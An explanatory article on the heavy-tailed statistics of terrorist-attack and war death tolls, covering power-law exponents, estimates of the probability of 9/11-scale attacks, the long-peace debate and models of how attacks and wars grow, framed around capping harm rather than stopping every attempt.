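# Heavy-tailed severity of attacks and capping harm instead of preventing every attempt

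## What is a heavy tail, and why does it matter for defense?

Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, but a small number kill very many. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. It gives defenders a choice between trying to stop more attacks and capping the harm a successful attack can do.

A few attacks caused a disproportionate share of terrorism deaths even in 2025, a comparatively quiet year. Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks that year, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), a yearly count by an Australian think tank. That is just under two deaths per attack. The deadliest attack, on a military position in Burkina Faso, killed 120 people, more than 60 times the average. The 20 deadliest, less than 1% of all attacks, caused 23% of the deaths.

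A single attack can determine whether global terrorism deaths rise or fall from one year to the next. The deadliest attack of 2024 killed 237 people. The deadliest of 2023, Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October, killed 1,150 by the Institute for Economics & Peace's count, out of 8,654 terrorism deaths worldwide that year and 1,286 in Israel since 2007. Global deaths fell by 11% in 2024, to 7,714, but they would have risen by about 3% if the October attack were excluded from the 2023 total.

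### Severity, tails and power laws

Severity is the size of the harm from one event, measured in deaths unless money or cases of disease suit the subject better. What counts as one event depends partly on the database. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database that gives each target, city and day its own entry, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three events. The Global Terrorism Index lists a three-day series of raids on several Burkinabe villages as one attack with 100 deaths. Combining attacks makes the largest events larger, so counts from different databases are only roughly comparable.

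The tail of a distribution is its largest events, those above some stated size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large events are much more common than a bell curve or an exponential distribution would allow. (In an exponential distribution, each additional death makes an event rarer by the same factor, so large events soon become vanishingly rare.)

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, avoids the term "heavy tails" as ambiguous and writes of "thick" and "fat" tails instead. In a broad class of these distributions, he explains, when several events add up to an exceptionally large total, the largest event nearly always accounts for almost all of it. An exceptionally bad decade for terrorism is therefore more likely to result from one disastrous attack than from every attack being somewhat worse than usual.

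Human height does not have a heavy tail, but the size of towns does, and Newman compares the two in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Most men are close to 180 cm tall, and the tallest man on record was less than five times the height of the shortest. New York, with 8 million people in the 2000 census, was more than 150,000 times the size of the smallest American town. The average therefore predicts a man's height fairly well but a city's population very poorly. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if Americans' heights had the same average but followed the same kind of distribution as city populations, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

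That kind of distribution is a power law, and it is the model that studies of terrorism and war most often fit. In a power law, events k times as large are rarer by a fixed power of k:

p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here p(x) is the relative frequency of events of size x, and α is the density exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The formula gives infinite frequencies as x approaches zero, so researchers fit it only above some minimum size, x_min.

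A planner usually wants to know how often events reach at least a given size. Adding up the frequencies of all sizes from x upward gives another power law, with an exponent smaller by one:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−ζ), where ζ = α − 1

The number ζ (zeta) is the tail exponent.

For terrorist attacks that killed at least 10 people, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimate α at 2.4 ± 0.1 in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. The tail exponent ζ, which is α − 1, is therefore 1.4. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer. Of the attacks that kill 10 or more people, roughly one in 25 kills 100 or more, and one in 630 kills 1,000 or more. Given the margin of error in α, the factor of 25 could be between 20 and 32. These ratios use ζ, which is easy to confuse with α. Comparisons of exact death counts use α, so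 attacks that kill exactly 100 people are about 250 times rarer than attacks that kill exactly 10.

The tail is heavy because each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks rarer by the same factor of 25. Under this power law, attacks that kill at least 10 people kill 35 on average. If severity instead followed an exponential distribution with the same minimum and average, one in 37 of these attacks would kill 100 or more, close to the power law's one in 25. But only about one in 160 quadrillion would kill 1,000 or more, compared with one in 625 under the power law. A defense therefore needs to prepare for attacks that kill a thousand people if severity follows the power law, but not if it follows the exponential.

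The rare large attacks also cause much of the harm. By Newman's formula for the tail's share of a total, attacks that kill at least 100 people would make up 4% of those that kill at least 10, but cause 40% of the deaths in that group. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 would make up less than 0.2% of the group and cause 16% of its deaths.

Not every heavy tail is a power law. The sizes of wildfires on US federal land span six orders of magnitude, and Newman suggests that they may follow a power law only up to a point, beyond which the largest fires are rarer than a power law predicts. Such departures matter for defense because they occur among the largest events, where data are scarcest.

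### What the exponent means for averages

The tail exponent determines how far past averages can guide planning.

If ζ is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite average. Any list of past events still has a finite average, but Newman explains that this figure never settles at a fixed value as more events are added. Every so often an event is large enough to pull the average up to a new level, and such events get larger as the record gets longer. An average from the past fifty years is therefore a poor guide to the next fifty.

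If ζ lies between 1 and 2, as it does for terrorism, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and squaring gives the largest events enormous weight. The 9,101 deadly attacks that Clauset and colleagues analyzed killed 4.35 people on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 31.58. The deadliest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. Leaving it out lowers the average only to about 4.05 but cuts the standard deviation to about 13, so that one attack accounts for more than four fifths of the measured variance. A safety margin of a set number of standard deviations works well for flood walls if floods follow a bell curve, but for terrorism it mostly reflects how bad the worst attack so far happened to be.

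If ζ is above 2, the average and the variance are both finite, and ordinary statistics become more dependable. Very large events still occur more often than they would under a bell curve.

Papers use different parameters to describe the same tail. Clauset and Woodard report the density exponent α. Taleb uses α for the exponent of the probability of exceeding a given size, which is called ζ here. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) fits a shape parameter ξ (xi), which equals 1/ζ and so rises as the tail gets heavier. Some authors call α − 1 the "Pareto exponent", for historical reasons according to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009). Anyone who mistook terrorism's tail exponent of 1.4 for a density exponent would wrongly conclude that the mean number of deaths per attack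 is infinite.

| Density exponent α | Tail exponent ζ = α − 1 | Shape parameter ξ = 1/ζ | Average | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.5 | infinite | infinite | Wars |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite | Threshold: above this ζ the average is finite |
| 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 | finite | infinite | Terrorist attacks with 10 or more deaths |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | finite | infinite | Threshold: above this ζ the variance is finite |
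| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | finite | finite | US sales of bestselling books |

The row for wars uses the estimate by Cirillo and Taleb, who also explain why the average cannot literally be infinite. No war can kill more people than are alive, and any quantity with an upper limit has a finite average. With a tail this heavy, though, the average depends heavily on that limit, so a limit far below the several billion deaths set by world population would greatly reduce it.

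### Fewer attacks, or smaller ones

The expected harm from terrorism over a year is the expected number of successful attacks multiplied by their average severity. A defense can reduce either number.

Police work, intelligence and physical security mostly reduce the number of successful attacks. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025 security services foiled 97% of terrorist plots involving a minor and 68% of plots involving only adults, so nearly a third of the adult plots got through. If prevention stops large and small plots at the same rate, fewer attacks remain, but their severity has the same heavy-tailed distribution as before. Prevention may stop large plots at a higher rate, because a plot that needs many people gives investigators more to find. In the West, attackers acting alone were three times more likely to carry out their attack than groups of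 two or more.

A cap is anything that stops a successful attack from exceeding a given severity. Fire doors are a simple example from outside terrorism, since they don't prevent a fire from starting but can keep it to one part of a building. A perfect cap at 100 deaths would leave the number of attacks unchanged, but attacks that would have killed 1,000 people would kill 100. The average and variance would be finite, whatever the value of ζ. How much harm this removes, compared with stopping more attempts, depends on the exponent and on how often the cap fails.

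The choice becomes more pressing if dangerous AI capabilities, such as help with designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks, become widely available. More people could then attempt attacks, including people acting alone, and no defense would stop every attempt. When severity is heavy-tailed, more successful attacks also make the worst one deadlier. Newman shows that the largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/ζ), so with terrorism's exponent, ten times as many successful attacks would make the deadliest one about five times as large. That estimate holds only if the exponent stays where it was in an era of guns and explosives, and AI might change that too. A reliable cap on the harm from each attack would keep the worst case fixed as the number of attacks rose, although total harm would still rise. Whether such a cap is available depends on the weapon, because a bomb does its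 damage within a limited radius, while a pathogen or self-spreading malware can keep reaching new victims until something stops it.

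## How deadly have terrorist attacks and wars been, and how likely are the largest?

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, collected figures on deadly conflicts of every size. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates in modern terms the two conclusions he drew from the wars of 1820 to 1945: the sizes of wars follow a power law, and new wars begin at random, at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). If both claims hold, years of peace don't make the next war less likely or smaller.

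Richardson's figures ran from single murders to world wars. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) gives a density exponent α of about 2.4 for events with up to roughly 1,000 deaths and about 1.5 for larger ones. The lower exponent for wars means that the very largest wars cause a much greater share of all deaths.

### The tail of terrorism

In 2005 Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* showed that large terrorist attacks lie on the same statistical curve as small ones. Analysts had previously treated the deadliest attacks as outliers. Clauset and Young used 7,088 attacks between 1968 and 2004 that killed or injured someone, and found that severity followed a power law with an exponent close to 2. Two years later Clauset and colleagues repeated the work with more data. For deaths alone, they estimated the exponent α at 2.38 ± 0.06, based on the 547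 attacks that killed at least 12 people. Very large attacks may still be planned differently from small ones, but they occur about as often as one would expect from the frequency of smaller attacks.

The 2007 paper also divides the attacks by place and by weapon. These estimates count deaths and injuries together.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Density exponent α | Most people killed or injured in one attack |
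|---|---|---|---|
| In OECD countries | 1,244 | 2.02 ± 0.09 | 5,012 |
| In other countries | 9,634 | 2.51 ± 0.07 | 5,213 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 5,012 |
| Fire | 133 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 1,200 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.37 ± 0.05 | 1,058 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.52 ± 0.07 | 5,213 |
| Knives | 254 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 107 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 2.17 ± 0.09 | 5,010 |

Terrorists attacked the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, less often than the rest of the world, but the severity of attacks there had a heavier tail. In the OECD, attacks with at least 1,000 casualties were about 10 times rarer than those with at least 100, compared with about 32 times rarer elsewhere. Clauset and Young had earlier found an even wider gap between the G7 countries and all others, with power-law exponents of 1.71 and 2.5 (a lower exponent means a heavier tail). They suggested that industrial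 technology puts more destructive power within reach of small groups. The later paper gives a more cautious interpretation because eight countries, led by Turkey and France, suffered 84% of the OECD's attacks, so politics must explain part of the difference.

Knife attacks and bombings have similar exponents, but the tail starts at three casualties for knives and 49 for explosives. The worst knife attack killed or injured 107 people, while the worst bombing killed or injured more than 5,200. A planner therefore needs to know where the tail starts and whether a physical limit cuts it off, as well as the exponent.

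Chemical and biological weapons have the lowest exponent, 1.5, at which the average would be infinite. But the estimate rests on only 19 attacks, so the historical record is thinnest for the weapons whose tail a defender would most like to know. The 1995 release of sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway dominates those 19. The database gives it 5,012 casualties, which Clauset and colleagues consider too high.

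The tail changed little over four decades. Attacks in the tail occurred every 6.9 days on average between 1977 and 1997 and every 5.3 days between 1998 and 2006. The number of smaller attacks in the database grew much faster, partly because the database began including many more domestic attacks in 1998.

The conditions that predict how often terrorists attack a country are poor predictors of how many people each attack kills. Clauset and colleagues took a regression model that predicts the number of attacks from factors such as a country's political institutions, income and past attacks, and refitted it to the deaths in each deadly attack. Its highest prediction was below 10 deaths, but the deadliest attack killed 2,749 people.

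### The probability of an attack as deadly as 9/11

Clauset and Woodard calculated the probability that at least one terrorist attack worldwide between 1968 and 2007 would be as deadly as the September 11 attack on New York. The database they used, begun by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lists 13,274 deadly attacks in those years. The 994 that killed at least 10 people make up the tail of the distribution.

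A short calculation gives a first answer. Under the power law, the chance that an attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about one in 2,600. With 994 attacks, the chance that at least one is that deadly is

1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^994 ≈ 32%

The estimate depends on where the tail starts. It would be only 18% if one power law with the same exponent covered all deadly attacks, from a single death upward. However, that power law predicts that 4% of deadly attacks kill 10 or more people, and the actual share was 7.5%.

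The short calculation treats the exponent as exactly known and the power law as the right model. To allow for error in both, Clauset and Woodard used a longer procedure:

1. Remove the New York attack from the data, so that it cannot raise the estimate of its own probability. The deadliest attack left is a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, with about 500 deaths.
2. Draw a new list of attacks at random from the real ones, equally long and with repeats allowed. One list may contain Sinjar twice and another not at all.
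3. Fit a tail model to the new list, either from 10 deaths upward or from whichever starting point gives the closest fit.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail reaches 2,749 deaths, counting the removed attack as one of the draws.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. The spread between lists shows how uncertain the average is.

They ran the procedure with three models of the tail: the power law; the log-normal, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve; and the stretched exponential, an exponential whose decline slows as severity grows. The last two can have heavy tails, but they eventually fall faster than any power law. The table gives the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, with all three tails starting at 10 deaths. Its last three columns are forecasts for 2012–2021, each assuming a different number of deadly attacks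 a year.

| Tail model | 1968–2007 | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 attacks a year | 10,000 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When the procedure also estimated where the tail starts, the power-law estimate of the chance of an attack the size of 9/11 in 1968–2007 rose to 35%, with a 90% confidence interval from 18% to 67%. The overall range of estimates is therefore 11–35%. Such an attack was unlikely, but not extremely so, even though 9/11 killed more than five times as many people as the next deadliest attack in the database.

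The highest estimate is three times the lowest because they come from different models, and the data do not show which model is right. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal is a curve, but a wide log-normal bends so gradually that it looks almost straight between 10 and 500 deaths, where nearly all the attacks lie. Of the 994 attacks in the tail, the power law predicts that only about 40 would kill 100 or more people and about four would kill 500 or more. The models differ clearly only above 500 deaths, and the record contains one attack that large.

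A statistical comparison found that the log-normal fit slightly better than the power law, and the power law slightly better than the stretched exponential, but differences that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78 and 0.44). Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, so the result also depends on how researchers carry out the test. For defense, the uncertainty grows with the size of the attack. A deadly attack is three times as likely to reach 2,749 deaths under the power law as under the log-normal, and the ratio is even higher for larger attacks.

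Fitting a separate power law to each type of weapon raised the estimate for 1968–2007 to 56%. The chance of such an attack was 37% for explosives, 12% for firearms, and 2% for chemical and biological weapons. The last figure is low because terrorists used these weapons so rarely that even a very heavy tail added little. It would not apply if many more people could make them.

All these estimates also reflect the defenses of the time. Attacks that the police stopped never entered the database, and whatever limited the harm from the others lowered their death tolls.

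### The forecasts against what followed

There are three columns of forecasts because the number of attacks had changed so sharply. The database has 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, a rise due mostly to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard gave an optimistic forecast for 400 deadly attacks a year, about the level of 1998–2002, one for 2,000, the level of 2007, and a pessimistic one for 10,000. They estimated the chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11 in 2012–2021 at 4–12%, 19–46% and 64–94%, respectively. They assumed that about 8% of deadly attacks would kill 10 or more people, a share that had held steady while the total rose twentyfold.

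Attacks became much more common than in the middle scenario. The Global Terrorism Database, a separate record kept at the University of Maryland, lists about 8,500 attacks for 2012, 16,800 for 2014 and 8,500 for 2019. Roughly half of them killed someone, or about 4,000 to 8,000 deadly attacks a year. Scaling the forecasts to 5,000 deadly attacks a year gives a chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths of about 42% under the log-normal and 80% under the power law.

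No single attack in the database reached that size. The deadliest was the massacre at Camp Speicher, near Tikrit in Iraq, where the Islamic State murdered captured air force cadets and soldiers in June 2014. Estimates of the death toll are as high as 1,700.

Such an attack was well within the forecasts. The power law predicts two or three attacks with at least 1,000 deaths in a decade if there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and six or seven if there are 5,000. Only Camp Speicher clearly reached 1,000. The decade is therefore some evidence against extending the power law unchanged into the thousands of deaths, and for a tail that falls off faster. This evidence is weak because the forecasts used RAND's database, which stopped in 2009, and the later counts came from the Global Terrorism Database. Up to 2007, the Global Terrorism Database listed 38,255 deadly attacks, almost three times as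 many as RAND's, partly because it defines terrorism more broadly.

### What counts as one attack

Clauset and Woodard also checked their results against the Global Terrorism Database. The database sometimes divided the deaths from an attack on several targets evenly between several entries, so Clauset and Woodard recombined these entries before fitting a curve. If they had instead split the New York attack into one entry for each tower, the largest event would have had about 1,375 deaths. Under the power law, attacks that kill at least 1,375 people are 2.6 times as common as attacks that kill at least 2,749.

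The repaired data had a tail starting at 39 deaths with an exponent of 2.91 ± 0.22, lighter than the tail in RAND's data, which had an exponent of 2.4. The estimated chance of an attack on the scale of 9/11 was nevertheless higher, at 53% (confidence interval 12% to 85%). The power law also fitted less well, perhaps because many death tolls in the database are round numbers such as 20, 100 or 200. Across resamples of the attacks, the exponents clustered around 2.93 and 2.4, with more of them near 2.4.

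The Global Terrorism Index counts Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 as a single attack with 1,150 deaths. RAND's rule of one entry per target, city and day would split it into dozens of attacks, the deadliest being the massacre at the Nova music festival, where more than 360 people died. Under the power law, attacks with at least 1,150 deaths are about a fifth as common as attacks with at least 360, so a forecaster could describe the same events as either one very rare attack or a moderately rare attack accompanied by many smaller ones.

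A defender faces the same question when setting a cap. A limit on deaths at each site would not limit the total if attackers could hit dozens of sites at once, so the relevant event is everything that one plan can cause.

In *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, Abdou and Johnson (2026) fitted power laws to individual deadly events, such as battles and raids, in the two countries between January 2023 and the late summer of 2025. Most of the exponents lie between 2.5 and 3.5, so the tails were about as heavy as terrorism's or lighter. In Yemen the exponent was 3.3 for most of 2023 and 2024, then fell to 2.9 in early 2025 and to 2.5 between April and July, when some of the largest battles took place. In Syria it fell from 2.9 to 2.6 over roughly the same months. Abdou and Johnson attribute the falls to fighters joining into larger groups and suggest that a falling exponent could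 warn of bigger battles.

That use is still speculative. The researchers did not test other distributions, and they acknowledge that the casualty reports are poor. The 95% confidence intervals for Syria overlap, so the fall in its exponent could be due to chance. After July 2025 the exponent rose to 3.5 in both countries, but the fitted curve for Yemen in that period differs from the data by as much as 65 percentage points, too poor a fit to support any conclusion.

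### The tail of war

A war combines thousands of such events into one, and the tail for wars is far heavier. Clauset analyzed the Correlates of War data, a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The list counts only battle deaths and leaves out wars with fewer than 1,000. Its largest entry is the Second World War, with 16.6 million. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, α is 1.53 ± 0.07. Raising the death threshold tenfold therefore makes wars only 3.4 times rarer, compared with 25 times for terrorist attacks.

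Both of Richardson's claims also fit nearly 60 more years of data, except that smaller wars do not follow the same curve. The intervals between wars averaged 1.91 years and are consistent with wars arriving at random at a constant rate. If nothing changes, this model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

Cirillo and Taleb went back much further and counted more kinds of death. They collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed at least 3,000 people, including both soldiers and civilians. The list includes civil wars and mass killings by dictators such as Stalin and Mao. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, the shape parameter ξ is about 1.5, or α = 1.67, which is close to Clauset's result despite the different data.

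Many of the death tolls are guesses. Historians' estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China center on 13 million, but the true figure could be a tenth of that. Historians also group separate campaigns under one name, such as "the Mongol invasions", which makes old conflicts look larger. To check whether such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb varied the death tolls within the range of published estimates and deleted up to 10% of the large conflicts at random. In more than 99% of the trials with deletions, ξ stayed above 1, so the fitted average remained infinite. Even doubling every death toll would leave a power law's exponent unchanged.

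World population keeps the true average finite, but the average of past wars is likely to be too low. The rare wars that would raise it most are the ones least likely to have happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb therefore estimate what they call a shadow mean, the average that the fitted tail implies once it includes wars larger than any on record. They first stretch the scale of deaths so that the upper limit moves to infinity:

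φ(Y) = L − H · log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here Y is the number of deaths in a war, L is the lower threshold of the tail and H is the upper limit, the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015. The formula hardly changes death tolls far below H, and changes a toll of 73 million by less than 1%. But φ(Y) grows without bound as Y approaches H, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit an ordinary unbounded tail to the transformed figures, convert the fitted curve back to real deaths and calculate its average.

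Each death toll here is rescaled to the 2015 world population, keeping the share of people killed the same. Among conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people, the plain average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, 2.08 times as high. The ratio falls from 2.88 with a threshold of 50,000 to 1.85 with a threshold of a million. Raising H to 9 billion increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

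The accuracy of the correction depends on the assumption that the tail keeps its shape almost up to the extinction of humanity. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, so nobody can check that assumption for wars that kill a larger share. Still, with any tail this heavy, someone who plans for the average past war will usually plan for too little.

### Have large wars become rarer?

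Since 1945 no war has been nearly as deadly as either world war, and historians call the period the long peace. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this peace is part of a long decline in violence. He compared wars by their death tolls relative to world population, which makes many old wars look worse than recent ones.

Cirillo and Taleb reject the conclusion, and say that even rescaled figures would not support it. In the unscaled data, they found that conflicts with more than 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and that the intervals varied by even more than that. If such conflicts arrive at random, 60 years without one will occur by chance about half the time. They also divided the years since 1500 into equal periods and found no significant difference in the number of large conflicts between them. But with so few very large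 wars, this test would detect only a big change, so the result is better evidence that a decline is unproven than that none took place.

Clauset used a simulation, first published in 2018, to test the long peace. It counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. States started 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years. The simulation keeps the date of every war and gives each one a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. Of the simulated histories, 62% contain a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, even though the chance that a war is large never changes. A period as violent as 1914–1939, which had ten large wars, is less common but still appears in 11%.

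By the same method, the postwar pattern would have to last about 100 more years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset estimated 100 to 140 years and said that a model with more information, such as where wars were fought and by whom, might shorten that time.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a different answer from nearly the same list of wars. They looked for the year that best divides the list into two periods with different distributions of battle deaths. Using the sizes of all 95 wars, not just the largest, they estimated that year to be 1950, when the Korean War began. Nygård told Apollon, a University of Oslo research magazine, that the wars after Korea killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

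The date of the break is uncertain. An earlier analysis by members of the group, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, dated it to 1965. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) lists 1939 and 1965 as likely alternatives to 1950. The date matters to the conclusion because a break in 1939 would put the Second World War in the peaceful period.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to measure war deaths in absolute numbers or relative to world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no decline in the absolute size of wars between 1816 and 2007, but a likely decline from 1947 onward after dividing battle deaths by world population. Dividing by population is suitable for estimating a person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objects to using it to test whether war itself has changed,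 because it assumes that population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has also grown so fast that almost any steady series of wars will appear to decline when deaths are divided by it. A defender who wants to know how many people the next war could kill needs the absolute numbers.

*After the Hemoclysm*, a working paper based on a different list of conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, finds that new wars began much less often after 1950. The drop remains among wars that killed more than the median number of soldiers, so it does not depend on dividing by population.

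These findings can be reconciled, since wars may have become fewer, and the typical war smaller, without any measurable change in the chance that one grows to the size of a world war. The Oslo method gets its statistical power from the many small and medium wars. The five large wars that Clauset counts after 1940 are too few to reveal a modest change. These datasets all end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That war has killed far more soldiers than Clauset's threshold for a large war, but one such war in the two decades after 2003 would fit either the old rate or the slower postwar one. Even Nygård, who believes that the world has become more peaceful, told Apollon that a third world war could in principle kill 150 million people.

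## Why do a few events grow so large while most stay small?

A fitted curve shows how often large attacks and wars occur, but not how they become large. A defender who wants to cap severity needs to know how they grow, because a limit works only if it interrupts that process.

### Groups that merge and break up

One explanation traces the severity of attacks to the size of the groups that carry them out. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed it in *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*, and Aaron Clauset and Frederik Wiegel generalized it in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*. Their version makes five assumptions:

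1. There is a large pool of people inclined toward terrorism. It stays the same size because new recruits replace anyone who leaves or dies.
2. These people form cells of any size, from one member upward.
3. Any two cells can merge, with a probability proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of possible contacts between their members.
4. A cell sometimes falls apart into single individuals.
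5. Every cell is equally likely to attack, whatever its size, and kills a number of people proportional to its membership.

Large cells merge more often than small ones, so a few become very large before they fall apart. Eventually merging and breakup balance, so the number of cells of each size stops changing.

The exponent follows from that balance. Let m_k be the share of all people who belong to cells with k members. In a large pool, merging removes far more cells of any given size than break-up does. The share therefore stays constant when merging creates cells of size k as fast as it absorbs them:

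m_k = ½ × (m_1·m_(k−1) + m_2·m_(k−2) + … + m_(k−1)·m_1)

The shares must also add up to 1, which is possible only if half of all people are on their own. The formula then puts an eighth of them in pairs, a sixteenth in groups of three and 5/128 in groups of four. For large cells, the share falls as k^(−3/2). A cell of size k contains k people, so the number of cells is proportional to the share divided by k, and it falls as k^(−5/2). Deaths are proportional to cell size, so the severity of attacks has a density exponent α of 5/2.

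The model's predicted exponent of 2.5 is close to the estimate of 2.4 for real attacks, but this agreement gives the model little support because it can produce a wide range of exponents. In the version that Abdou and Johnson use, the exponent is 2.5 + δ, where δ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 depending on how well large groups hold together, so the exponent can be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) rejects the idea that the model's validity depends on an exponent of 2.5, or even on a power law.

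*Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (Huo, Manrique and colleagues, 2024) presents some direct evidence of merging, in data on fighters who gather into clusters and scatter when they sense danger, much as fish do. But the model also depends on larger groups carrying out deadlier attacks, and data on terrorist organizations are evidence against that.

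Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, followed 910 organizations between 1968 and 2008. An organization's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by organizations that had already made more than 100 attacks killed 5.1. Among 80 organizations with rough membership estimates, they found no significant link between an organization's size and the death toll of its deadliest attack after accounting for the number and pace of its attacks. Large organizations killed more people in total because they attacked more often. The median wait for the next attack fell from 124 days after an organization's first attack to 21 days after its 25th.

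Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that explanations based on merging look increasingly unlikely. The one defense of the model is that cells from different organizations sometimes work together, so the relevant pool may be wider than any single organization. That would explain how a small organization can carry out a very large attack, but it also makes the model harder to test.

If the model is right, arresting or scattering cells does little to limit severity, because the exponent is the same however cells break up. Slowing all merging by the same factor wouldn't change the exponent either, since the rate cancels out of the balance. It would lower the maximum cell size, but in a large pool that maximum is far above any realistic cell. Capping severity would require a smaller pool or something that stops large groups from coordinating. Neither would work if a weapon let one person kill thousands.

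### Longer plans and the risk of being caught

A rival explanation doesn't depend on group size. Clauset and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the longer terrorists plan, the deadlier the attack can be, but the more likely it is that police stop them or that they give up. Suppose that potential severity grows exponentially at a rate g, and that the number of surviving plans shrinks exponentially at a rate h. A plan needs a time of ln(x)/g to reach severity x, and the share of plans that survive that long is

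e^(−h·ln(x)/g) = x^(−h/g)

The result is a power law with tail exponent ζ = h/g. If terrorists and governments are about evenly matched, ζ is near 1 and α is near 2. A slight advantage for governments raises both a little. Terrorism's ζ of 1.4 would mean that about 62% of plans fail each time their potential severity doubles.

The evidence for this explanation is anecdotal. Planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 began around 1996. The four men who tried to bomb the London Underground on 21 July 2005 appear to have copied the bombings of two weeks earlier, and none of their main charges exploded. But the explanation fits the finding that small, new groups carry out attacks as deadly as those of large ones.

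In this model, police work reduces the number of attacks and also makes the tail lighter, because larger attacks take longer to plan and police have more time to stop them. The type of weapon or target can also limit severity, however long the planning lasts. Technology that speeds up planning would make the tail heavier. If AI let plotters increase potential severity twice as fast while plans failed at the same rate, the tail exponent ζ would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and average severity would be infinite unless something else bounded it.

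AI could also affect the number of attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch found that the size of an organization limits how often it attacks, because people have to plan each attack. They expected this to hold even for cyberattacks, unless general artificial intelligence advanced.

### Escalation

Wars can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. To find out which matters most, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, used estimates of battle deaths for each year of each war between 1946 and 2008. Their data cover 299 civil wars, including some with foreign involvement, and 22 wars between states or involving a state and an outside group. For each pair of consecutive years they calculated an escalation factor:

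λ = deaths next year / deaths this year

A factor of 2 means deaths doubled, and a factor of 0.5 means they halved. The civil wars that lasted more than a year yielded 1,415 factors, and the interstate wars yielded 97.

In 44% of cases, a civil war's recorded deaths were exactly the same as the year before, partly because the database often spreads a multi-year death toll evenly across the years. But each further year of war carries a 10% risk that deaths will roughly double and a 1% risk that they will increase tenfold or more. Falls of the same proportions are about equally likely. In Guatemala's civil war, about 2,000 people died in most years, but the figure rose to 10,000 a year in the early 1980s before falling back.

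Expected deaths rise even if a war is as likely to escalate as to de-escalate. If a war that kills 1,000 people a year is equally likely to grow tenfold or shrink to a tenth, the next year's toll will be either 10,000 or 100, an average of 5,050. After several years of such changes, most wars are small and a few are enormous.

Escalation helps explain the sizes of past wars, along with duration and initial intensity. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars by drawing each one's length and first-year deaths from the historical record and keeping deaths constant from year to year. The simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. When they instead varied yearly deaths using escalation factors drawn from the record, the simulated sizes closely matched the real ones.

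Civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths a year tend to de-escalate, and the tendency gets stronger as deaths rise. Interstate wars show no such tendency, so a large one is as likely to grow further as to shrink. Since 1946, the average interstate war has killed 93,334 soldiers, compared with 20,858 for the average civil war, although civil wars have lasted longer (3.5 years against 2.1).

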